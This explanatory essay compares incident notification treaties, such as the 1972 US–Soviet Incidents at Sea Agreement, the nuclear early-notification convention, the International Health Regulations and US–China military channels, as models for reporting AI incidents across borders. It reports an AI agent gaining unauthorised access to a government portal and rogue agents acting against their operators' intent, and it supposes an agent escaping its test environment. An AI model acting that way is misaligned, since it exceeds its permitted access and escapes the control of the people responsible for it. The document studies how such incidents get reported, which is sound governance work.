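# Incident notification treaties and what they offer for reporting AI incidents across borders

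## What a duty to notify is made of

An incident notification treaty commits states to tell each other about dangerous events of a defined kind. It has to specify who must tell whom, and how soon, when something dangerous happens in one country and may reach another. Governments have settled these questions for incidents between warships, releases of radiation and outbreaks of disease. In 2026 the questions became pressing for artificial intelligence as well, after an AI agent (a system that carries out long series of actions on computers with little supervision) run by an American company got into an Australian government website.

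Most of the experience with duties to notify comes from three agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (in full, the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas) in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It sets rules for warships and military aircraft and requires the two navies to inform each other of collisions. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (the Early Notification Convention) in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges states to warn others of nuclear accidents whose radiation may cross a border. The International Health Regulations (IHR), in their 2005 version, are the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on reporting and responding to health events that may spread between countries.

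AI has no comparable treaty. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They were still developing it on 12 November, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some jurisdictions have their own reporting laws, but Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report.

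### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, has proposed definitions that separate harm that occurred from harm that might have. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

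- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is the same kind of event, except that it "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption.

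A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, not AI incidents, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both near misses and events that did harm as incidents. If an agent escapes its test environment and the company's staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, two governments that had promised to report "AI incidents" to each other could disagree in good faith about whether the promise covered it. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* presents the definitions as a shared point of reference that still leaves each jurisdiction free to choose its scope. That freedom is convenient for domestic law, but a treaty would lose much of its point if each party could decide what it covered.

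The party best able to observe such an event will often be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### The seven parts

A notification rule has seven parts: a trigger, a notifier, a recipient, a deadline, required content, a way for others to check, and consequences for reporting or failing to report. The opening articles of the Early Notification Convention cover several of these parts under separate headings, including scope, notification, the functions of the IAEA and the information a state must provide. A rule can set strict requirements for one part and almost none for another.

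The trigger is the condition that activates the duty. Drafters can tie it to harm that has already happened, or to a type of event that is alarming in itself. The IHR do the latter for a short list of diseases. A single case of smallpox, SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) or a novel human influenza obliges a state to notify, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They propose a similar rule for AI where three conditions hold together: the time for intervening is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. The three events on their list are AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's systems, and a developer's loss of control over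 an AI system.

Gomez and colleagues then tested ten incidents against a set of eight criteria that included this list. Under the criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two warranted an alert and three needed no international response. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot that they themselves describe as a near miss. Ten cases picked by the framework's designers cannot give a failure rate, but the ricin case suggests that even a framework with a special test for near misses can fail to flag one.

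Many countries have no notification duty triggered specifically by AI incidents and rely on duties from other fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that an AI incident involving no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may therefore trigger no duty to notify, however severe its consequences.

In all three agreements the state carries the duty to notify, although it is often not the first to know of an incident. The Early Notification Convention covers accidents at the facilities of private persons and companies as well as the state's own, so a government may have to report on a reactor it does not run. The operator has to inform the government, which then has to inform other countries, and either step can fail. The second step failed with SARS. Health authorities in Guangdong reported a cluster of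 unusual pneumonia to the ministry in Beijing in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until early February 2003, according to Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. For AI, even the first step is weak in most places. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes to strengthen it by having AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through named points of contact and telephone lines that operate day and night.

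The Australian case shows why the choice of recipient matters. In June 2026 an agent belonging to the American developer OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for health statistics. The company identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The older treaties instead rely on a contact point, a named office in each state that sends and receives notifications.

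A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. The Australian government waited at least ten weeks after the breach to be notified, but perhaps as little as ten days after OpenAI identified it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters in October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident of a finding. He did not commit to a timeline, and he acknowledged that the company should have been faster in this case. This formula calls for quick notice but lets the notifier decide when the clock starts. National rules also vary. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found an existing six-hour duty in India that extends to some AI-assisted attacks, while duties elsewhere require only "prompt" or "timely" notice, with no fixed period.

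Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, provides a rough measure of current practice. It examined 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended, and found a median of 70 days between the first such action and public disclosure. The figure, which appears in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, comes from a firm that works in AI security, and some victims may have heard privately before the public did.

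In the same count, only 12% of the incidents came with the exact model and version of the agents involved, and 24% with a full account of the root cause. Rules in other fields specify what a notifier must supply. American life-science laboratories, for instance, must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours after an organism escapes containment, and must give a narrative of the incident with a timeline.

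Checking by others includes any means for outsiders to test a notification or discover a missing one. Under the IHR, the WHO can send a state a verification request, a formal question about an event the state has not reported, and the state must answer. For AI, much of the checking so far has been informal. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators.

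The last part is the consequences, both for those who report and for those who do not. India's AI governance guidelines, for example, keep the national database of AI incidents separate from penalties, so that companies do not risk punishment by reporting to it.

### Warning and learning

Notification serves two purposes, which call for different rules. The first is to warn others while an event is still unfolding so that they can protect themselves. According to the preamble of the Early Notification Convention, states need to provide information as early as possible to minimize the consequences across borders. The second is to help engineers and regulators learn from the event afterwards, by finding the cause and preventing a repeat. A warning can be worth sending even if it is incomplete or partly wrong, but an account of causes has little value until someone has investigated. Lehane encountered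 this difference among governments, remarking that some want a deep analysis first while others want to know as soon as the company does.

One answer is to ask for both in sequence. The 2025 proposal for an incident regime asks for the 24-hour notice first, so that the agency can coordinate containment, and the fuller account later. The two reports may need different readers, since people who can disconnect a server can seldom redesign a training process.

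Near misses matter mostly to the second purpose. Once the danger has passed there may be nothing left to contain, but the same failure could recur in another company's system. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses, and GovAI recommends adding such a duty to the rules in the EU and the American states. It also recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious events. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view on investigation by drawing on the record of transport, where investigative boards look for root causes and their findings lead to safety measures.

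Learning from incidents is also hard to combine with assigning blame for them, because people who expect a fine for what they disclose have a reason not to volunteer it. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and concluded that systems which pursue both safety learning and accountability are rare in practice. They suggest building a separate system for each goal. Their cases are all domestic, however, and a state that reports to other states has more to fear than fines.

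### Why a state may stay silent

Consider a government that knows of a dangerous event and can either report it or say nothing. Reporting brings a benefit B, the help and goodwill gained, and a cost C, the damage that disclosure does through lost trade, embarrassment or a rival's knowledge of a weakness. Silence costs nothing unless others find out anyway. They do so with probability q, and the state then suffers a loss L for having hidden the event. Reporting is therefore worth B − C and silence is worth −qL on average, so the state gains by reporting when

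B + qL > C.

Take B = 2, L = 10 and C = 5. Reporting leaves the state at B − C = −3. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.2, silence leaves it at −2 on average, so it stays silent. If q is 0.5, silence leaves it at −5 on average, so it reports. The state is indifferent at q = (C − B)/L = 0.3. The model and numbers are illustrative.

They do make it easy to see what a treaty might change. Raising the help on offer from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. With help still at 2, doubling the cost of disclosure to 10 raises the threshold to 0.8. At a cost of 13 the threshold exceeds 1, so the state would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. A state whose secret comes out usually bears the ordinary cost of disclosure too, only later, so L has to include that cost as well as the penalty for concealment.

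Malani and Laxminarayan built a fuller version of this reasoning for disease. Their model has a country that may suffer an outbreak, trading partners that can impose sanctions, and the WHO, which can send medical aid. In its basic form the country reports when

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)]y.

Here S is the cost of the sanctions that follow a report, p(0) is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without outside aid, p(c) is the lower chance with an amount of aid c, and y is the loss of life at home. The left side corresponds to C and the right side to B. Discovery enters the model only when trading partners can act on suspicion. Sanctions against a country that has not reported then increase reporting, because silence no longer guarantees open borders. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) presents the later version of the model, in which,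 again, not all sanctions discourage reporting.

Some of their results suggest that better detection may not solve the problem. An improved diagnostic test makes a report more credible, so trading partners respond to it with harsher sanctions, and they worry less about a country that reports nothing. Both effects weaken the incentive to report. The country may also invest less in surveillance, since it has little reason to look for something it would rather not announce. The simple inequality leaves out this effect on surveillance because it assumes the government already knows there is something to report. A deadline that runs from discovery could have the same problem, because it gives no one a reason to search. OpenAI found the Australian breach during a retrospective review of 50 petabytes of data, which it started only after a separate incident in July.

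Governments' reporting seems to respond to incentives, and the costs of disclosure can be large. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compares African meningitis reports before and after two changes. In 1988, vaccination requirements for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, began to make an admitted outbreak more costly. Reporting fell, especially among countries that had earlier recorded relatively few cases. After 1996, a new mechanism supplied vaccines, and reporting rose among countries that had previously reported no outbreaks. Other things also changed over those years, so these associations may not be causal. *Concealing Disease*, which analyses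 how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also finds evidence that delays come partly from unwillingness to report, and not only from weak surveillance.

All of that evidence concerns disease, so applying it to AI is an inference. A frontier developer deciding whether to tell its own government about an incident faces a similar calculation, but it risks liability and lost customers rather than closed borders. Two of GovAI's recommendations fit the model closely. Trial safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, would lower C. Rules on what data a developer must preserve would make it harder to stay ignorant of an incident.

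## The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and its record

In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union built up an ocean-going navy, and its ships and aircraft began to meet American ones at close range. According to Pedrozo (2012), *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, the encounters included low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships and mock attacks. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from an American carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another carrier, the USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea on its next approach, killing its whole crew.

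Soviet spy ships disguised as trawlers had been getting in the way of American ships since the early 1960s, and some had hit them. McKinney (2019), in a review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, points out that these ships carried no weapons, which limited how far a clash could go. But by the end of the decade, warships were deliberately risking collisions with each other.

The United States proposed talks in April 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. To prepare for them, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of American options and likely Soviet positions. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to naval staffs discussing a practical problem away from political attention.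 President Nixon's Moscow summit, planned for the end of May 1972, also helped. According to an article by the naval historian Winkler for the U.S. Naval Institute, when Nixon announced the trip, the deputy head of the American delegation, Herbert Okun, concluded that there would be a deal, because leaders want agreements to sign at summits.

### Rules of conduct and a small duty to inform

Most of the Incidents at Sea Agreement is about seamanship. Articles II to V set rules for commanders, starting with a duty to follow the letter and spirit of the international rules for preventing collisions. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Commanders may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Pilots must approach the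 other side's ships and aircraft with caution, especially when a carrier is launching or recovering planes, and they may not perform aerobatics over ships. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

Three later articles deal with communication. Article VI requires notice of planned actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead. The notice goes out through the ordinary international warning systems for mariners and airmen, so it reaches everyone in the area, not only the other navy. Under Article VII, the two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents that have already happened. They do this through naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its country's embassy in the other's capital. Article IX provides for a yearly meeting to review how the agreement is working.

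Article VII imposes only a weak duty to notify. It sets no deadline, requires only appropriate information, and has no penalty for failing to notify. These omissions mattered little because both navies were normally present at an incident, so neither could hide it from the other. In the previous section's model, the chance of discovery, q, was close to 1. The attachés therefore mostly passed on complaints, or one side's version of events, about incidents the other side already knew of.

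The two governments had accepted a purer duty to notify eight months earlier, in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on 30 September 1971. Each must tell the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. A government that has lost control of a weapon may be the only one that knows, so the other depends on being told, whereas the navies seldom depended on each other for news of an incident. The 1971 agreement provides for consultations when both sides want them, but sets no yearly meeting.

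The hardest point in the naval talks was how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. The Soviet side wanted the text to specify distances, but the US Navy refused and insisted on general rules of good conduct. Moss, a researcher at the U.S. Naval War College, recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the agreement became possible only when the Soviets gave way, with a promise that the parties could return to the question. It was still unsettled in 2016, when the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained that the agreement gave no distances.

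The refusal left it unclear what justified a complaint. A radar track could show whether a pilot had broken a fixed limit, but without one the navies have to argue about whether an approach was cautious enough. Moss thinks fixed distances may now make sense, partly because radar and satellite positioning make them easy to measure, and partly because American commanders have a duty to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, which is hard to judge from a fast, low pass.

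The first review, in Washington in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The navies also worked out a code of signals that let one captain tell another what he was about to do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, for example, UY2 means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises, and ZL3 means that it has received a signal but not understood it. Such signals can prevent a misreading within minutes, long before any attaché hears of the encounter.

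### From a ship's report to the annual review

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, details the American side of the procedure. A ship or aircraft that may have experienced a violation reports it promptly by message. The message must give enough detail, such as positions, courses, speeds and the signals exchanged, for the head of the navy to discuss the matter with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. Commanders must not delay the message to collect evidence.

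A detailed written report follows within 15 working days. It contains a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, video, which the instruction calls by far the most convincing evidence of a violation. The fleet commander adds an evaluation, and the report becomes the basis for discussion at the next annual review. An American unit accused by the Russians must follow the same procedure. A fuller account thus follows the early notice, as in the 2025 proposal for AI incidents.

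The instruction says that talks with the attaché are not diplomatic protests, which should go through diplomatic channels. It also says that incident details do not normally need to be classified. Both points make it easier for officers to present their case to the other side.

The procedure came under strain in 1980. That spring the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. By American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, less than five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it.

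*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) credits a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, with stopping the postponement. Cifrino argued that the Soviets could treat a delay as a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He also argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so repeated violations were a reason to attend. The American delegation flew to Moscow and raised the Harlan County case there.

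### Compliance during the Cold War

The agreement is most often credited with cutting incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. The round numbers come with no definition of an incident and no adjustment for how often the two fleets met.

The evidence that incidents declined is stronger than the evidence for how much they declined. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler's history finds a sharp decline in both number and severity. The agreement's first hard test came in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war. The two fleets had no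 serious incidents. Pedrozo partly credits the agreement, though both navies also had an obvious reason to be careful that month.

The yearly meetings continued after détente collapsed, but with less hospitality. In 1980 the Americans turned down lavish social events outside Moscow, and the Soviet delegates repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation to Washington was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. Winkler still describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial. In 1985, after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the May review until November. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the agreement was the only direct contact between the two militaries for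 part of the decade, and the delegations also used it to discuss other matters.

Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review meeting and it stopped. He said the US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers.

A faster correction came later that year. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner KAL 007 west of Sakhalin, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should stop, and they did. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) adds that the Soviet delegation was conciliatory at the 1984 review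 and spoke openly about its ships' conduct.

The most famous collision after 1972 fell largely outside the agreement, which covered only the high seas. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that were sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The dispute was about innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a state's territorial sea without threatening it. The United States had been asserting this right through a programme of deliberate transits that President Carter began in 1979. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the American think tank CNAS, lists Soviet "shouldering" of American ships in the 1980s as a violation of the agreement. That may be right for incidents on the high seas, but the Black Sea case is better evidence of the agreement's narrow scope.

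The annual review still helped to settle the matter. That summer a Soviet admiral told the meeting that the American transits were needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and recommended at home that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage. In return, in McKinney's reading, the United States tacitly accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right off the Soviet coast.

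In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a similar forum for encounters on land and in territorial waters. A joint US–Soviet working group used the naval agreement as its model, and the two countries signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in June 1989.

### After 2014

Russia inherited the agreement from the Soviet Union, and the reviews have continued, though Moss mentions breaks of several years. They continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By 2016, the US Navy had stopped communicating regularly with Russia but still held the annual review, Copp (2016) reported in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. The delegations met in Moscow in June 2016, Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, Moscow in July 2018 and Washington in July 2019. They missed 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021,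 according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

It is less clear whether the meetings continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Winkler wrote at the end of 2023 that the agreement was still in place. Two weeks into the war, the U.S. Navy was still preparing for the next review. Its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a service-wide message, gave commands instructions for reporting incidents with Russia before the review. Neither source establishes that the delegations met again.

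In the same message, the navy admitted that the procedure was failing at its first step, because American units were underreporting incidents with Russian forces. This left the navy with an incomplete picture and a weaker position at the reviews. One cause seems to have been that units confused two standards. They already judged whether an encounter was "safe and professional", but an encounter that met that standard could still violate the agreement. Units might not report a simulated attack from beyond visual range at all. The navy told its commands to report when in doubt. Any count of incidents from those years, half a century after the signing, is therefore probably too low.

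Some of the encounters that became public were very close. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. In February 2017 another came within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Winkler, writing after the Donald Cook incident, called such episodes rare hiccups in the life of the agreement, but Moss, writing at the end of 2017, saw them as a reason to revise it.

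On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone in international airspace over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. The drone was lost. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that these actions would have violated the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned military craft, a natural choice at the time, so a rule written to protect pilots did not cover a drone flown from the ground.

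According to the CNAS study, rules of this kind would probably not have prevented the drone collision, since they cannot stop a state that wants to break them. A wider definition would at least have made the collision a violation that the Americans could raise with the attaché and at the next review.

### Why it worked

American accounts of the agreement's success emphasize its channels of communication. Winkler considers it essential to the agreement's durability that the navies talk through attachés instead of foreign ministries and that they meet every year. His dissertation compares this with the 1950s, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes and took their grievances over shot-down aircraft to the United Nations, with mixed results. Officers could also be franker with each other than diplomats could. Before the first review, Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American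 side, told his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to accept that the Russians could be right.

Privacy made it easier for the two sides to be frank. Before 1972, the incidents had produced accusing headlines in the *New York Times* and *Pravda*. Afterwards, the US Navy stamped its papers for the reviews to restrict them to American and Soviet readers. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same today, when the other side's video of an encounter would probably already be public. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article.

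Symmetry is another explanation. Both countries had large ocean-going fleets, both wanted freedom of navigation, and each could retaliate in kind. Pedrozo cites this symmetry to argue against a similar agreement with China, whose navy was much weaker in 2012 and whose view of the law of the sea differs greatly from the American one. The Soviet navy also gained standing from the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought his counterparts valued it because it set them apart from the other Soviet services. That would help explain why they were so anxious to repair it after the KAL 007 affair.

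Alternatively, both navies may already have wanted restraint, and the agreement may have recorded a change that was coming anyway. McKinney notes that the Soviets seem to have welcomed the talks because they feared that one of their young and inexperienced officers might set off a confrontation between the superpowers. Zhang, a Chinese historian who worked from American records of the negotiations, thinks both governments cared mainly about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The American refusal to fix distances and the narrow treatment of submarines both fit this reading.

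The fall in incidents after 1972 doesn't show which explanation is right, because a shared wish for restraint would have reduced them with or without a treaty. Specific corrections are better evidence. Soviet ships stopped harassing the KAL 007 recovery after the Americans complained, and the US Navy changed how its fighters approached bombers after the Soviets complained. Neither navy could have learned from a general wish to avoid war which of its habits the other found dangerous. However, these examples come from American officers, and McKinney's main criticism of Winkler's history is that it uses almost no Russian sources. A Soviet account might give different reasons for the same changes.

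The years after 2014 are evidence that channels for communication are not enough without restraint. From 2016 to 2019 the delegations met every summer under the same rules, yet low passes and close intercepts continued. A review can help correct a pilot who flew that way against his superiors' wishes, but if they ordered the flight to send a message, a complaint only confirms that the other navy received it.

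## US–China military channels modelled on it, 1998–2023

The United States began to build similar arrangements with China in the late 1990s. By 2015 the two militaries had a yearly forum, rules for encounters, a memorandum on notification and a secure telephone line. The American and Soviet navies started with fewer formal arrangements in 1972. But China refused or did not respond in most of the crises where Washington wanted to use these channels.

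### A forum without rules

The US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998 (Department of Defense, 1998). Delegations led by an admiral or general meet each year for two or three days, with an agenda both sides must approve. Between meetings, working groups of specialists study particular topics. Either side can propose a special meeting on a matter of concern, but the other must agree to it. The delegations keep the details of their talks private and release only an agreed summary.

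The privacy and the yearly meetings follow the 1972 model, but the American delegation did not want the phrase "incidents at sea" in the title because of its Cold War associations. Winkler, a consultant to that delegation, recalls this in his 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

The agreement also lacks most of what the 1972 text required. It sets no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave and only suggests that delegates might discuss how to avoid accidents and how ships should communicate when they meet. Mark Valencia, a scholar of maritime policy, writes in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* that it has been little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". The agreement does not require the two governments to exchange information about collisions. After a collision, either government can ask for a meeting but cannot insist on one.

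### The code and memoranda of 2014

Rules of conduct followed in April 2014, when the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a gathering of naval chiefs held every two years, met in Qingdao, China, and endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Twenty years earlier, the symposium had considered and dropped a Pacific version of the 1972 agreement, but its members kept the idea of signals between ships. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* describes a draft of the code as a handbook for unexpected meetings, with green, yellow and red flares for different situations and a list of English terms for radio messages.

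The code has been of some use. When the USS Fort Worth met a Chinese warship in the South China Sea in 2015, both used the code and behaved professionally, according to an American admiral whom U.S. Indo-Pacific Command quotes. But the code is not legally binding, and it applies only to naval ships and aircraft. Most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft, as *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out.

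The United States and China signed two memoranda in November 2014. According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, the memoranda fulfilled a suggestion that President Xi Jinping had made to President Obama at their Sunnylands summit in 2013.

The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) covers encounters between ships, and a supplement of September 2015 added encounters between aircraft. The memorandum draws on the 1972 US–Soviet ban on simulated attacks, but its obligations are softer. Crews should follow the air rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). Valencia says the US–Soviet text uses "shall", while the US–China ones use "should" and "may".

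He also notes that pilots may decide for themselves what counts as a safe distance. The 1972 agreement did not specify distances either, but the two navies agreed on what they were trying to prevent. American officials call many Chinese intercepts over the South China Sea unsafe and unprofessional, while China considers them professional and appropriate.

The Department of Defense (2014) signed a memorandum with the Chinese ministry on "notification of major military activities". One annex covers briefings on white papers and other strategy documents, and another covers invitations to watch exercises, which the host sends at least eight weeks ahead. Despite its title, the memorandum has little to do with incidents. All of these exchanges are voluntary, and neither side may pass on what it learns to third parties without written consent.

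### A telephone line with a right to refuse

The US and Chinese presidents have had a secure line since 1998. In February 2008, in Shanghai, the two militaries agreed on their own, the Defense Telephone Link. *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (Patterson 2008) describes the years of talks that led to the agreement. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April, to congratulate China's new defence minister on his promotion.

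The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex to the notification memorandum, sets out how to arrange a call. The side requesting the call sends a written proposal, normally 48 hours ahead, with the names of the two officials, the reason and a suggested time. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours. If the two sides cannot agree on a time for the officials named, either can propose someone more junior.

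Calls on the link normally require 48 hours' notice, but the annex lets either side request one without notice during a crisis. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, treat the notice period as a reason why the link is too slow for AI, which is right only for ordinary calls. A more serious weakness is that the mechanism is voluntary. A government that refuses every call has followed the procedure if it does so in writing within a day. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents gave the parties no such choice.

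### When Washington called

The two earliest failures came before the defence link existed, and accounts of them differ. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained its crew.

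Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered in both cases. For 2001, however, Freeman and McFarland describe a different failure: China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The delay was dangerous because a crew was in detention. The consultative agreement was in force throughout but neither prevented the collision nor resolved it.

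In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China listed eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three cancelled a planned talk between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China Daily reported that a spokesman for China's defence ministry called the countermeasures a "necessary warning".

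Six months later, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, according to the statement in *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (The Vibes, 2023). China confirmed the refusal. Its defence ministry's spokesman said that by using force the United States had failed to create the "due atmosphere" for a conversation (quoted in Mo, *China rejects US call for phone talks*, 2023). The American side had understood the link to be meant for exactly this kind of event.

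A call did help in the autumn of 2020. Beijing had misread a series of American moves as a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). Milley used the defence link to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings between experts and retired officers, which had conveyed Chinese worries to the Pentagon.

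The public record probably overrepresents failures, because American officials announce refused calls and have less reason to announce routine ones. Under the 2015 annex, the two militaries should review all proposed calls annually, but they publish the outcome only if they think it appropriate. A handful of famous cases is therefore not enough to estimate how often calls succeed.

### A reward to withdraw, or a habit worth keeping

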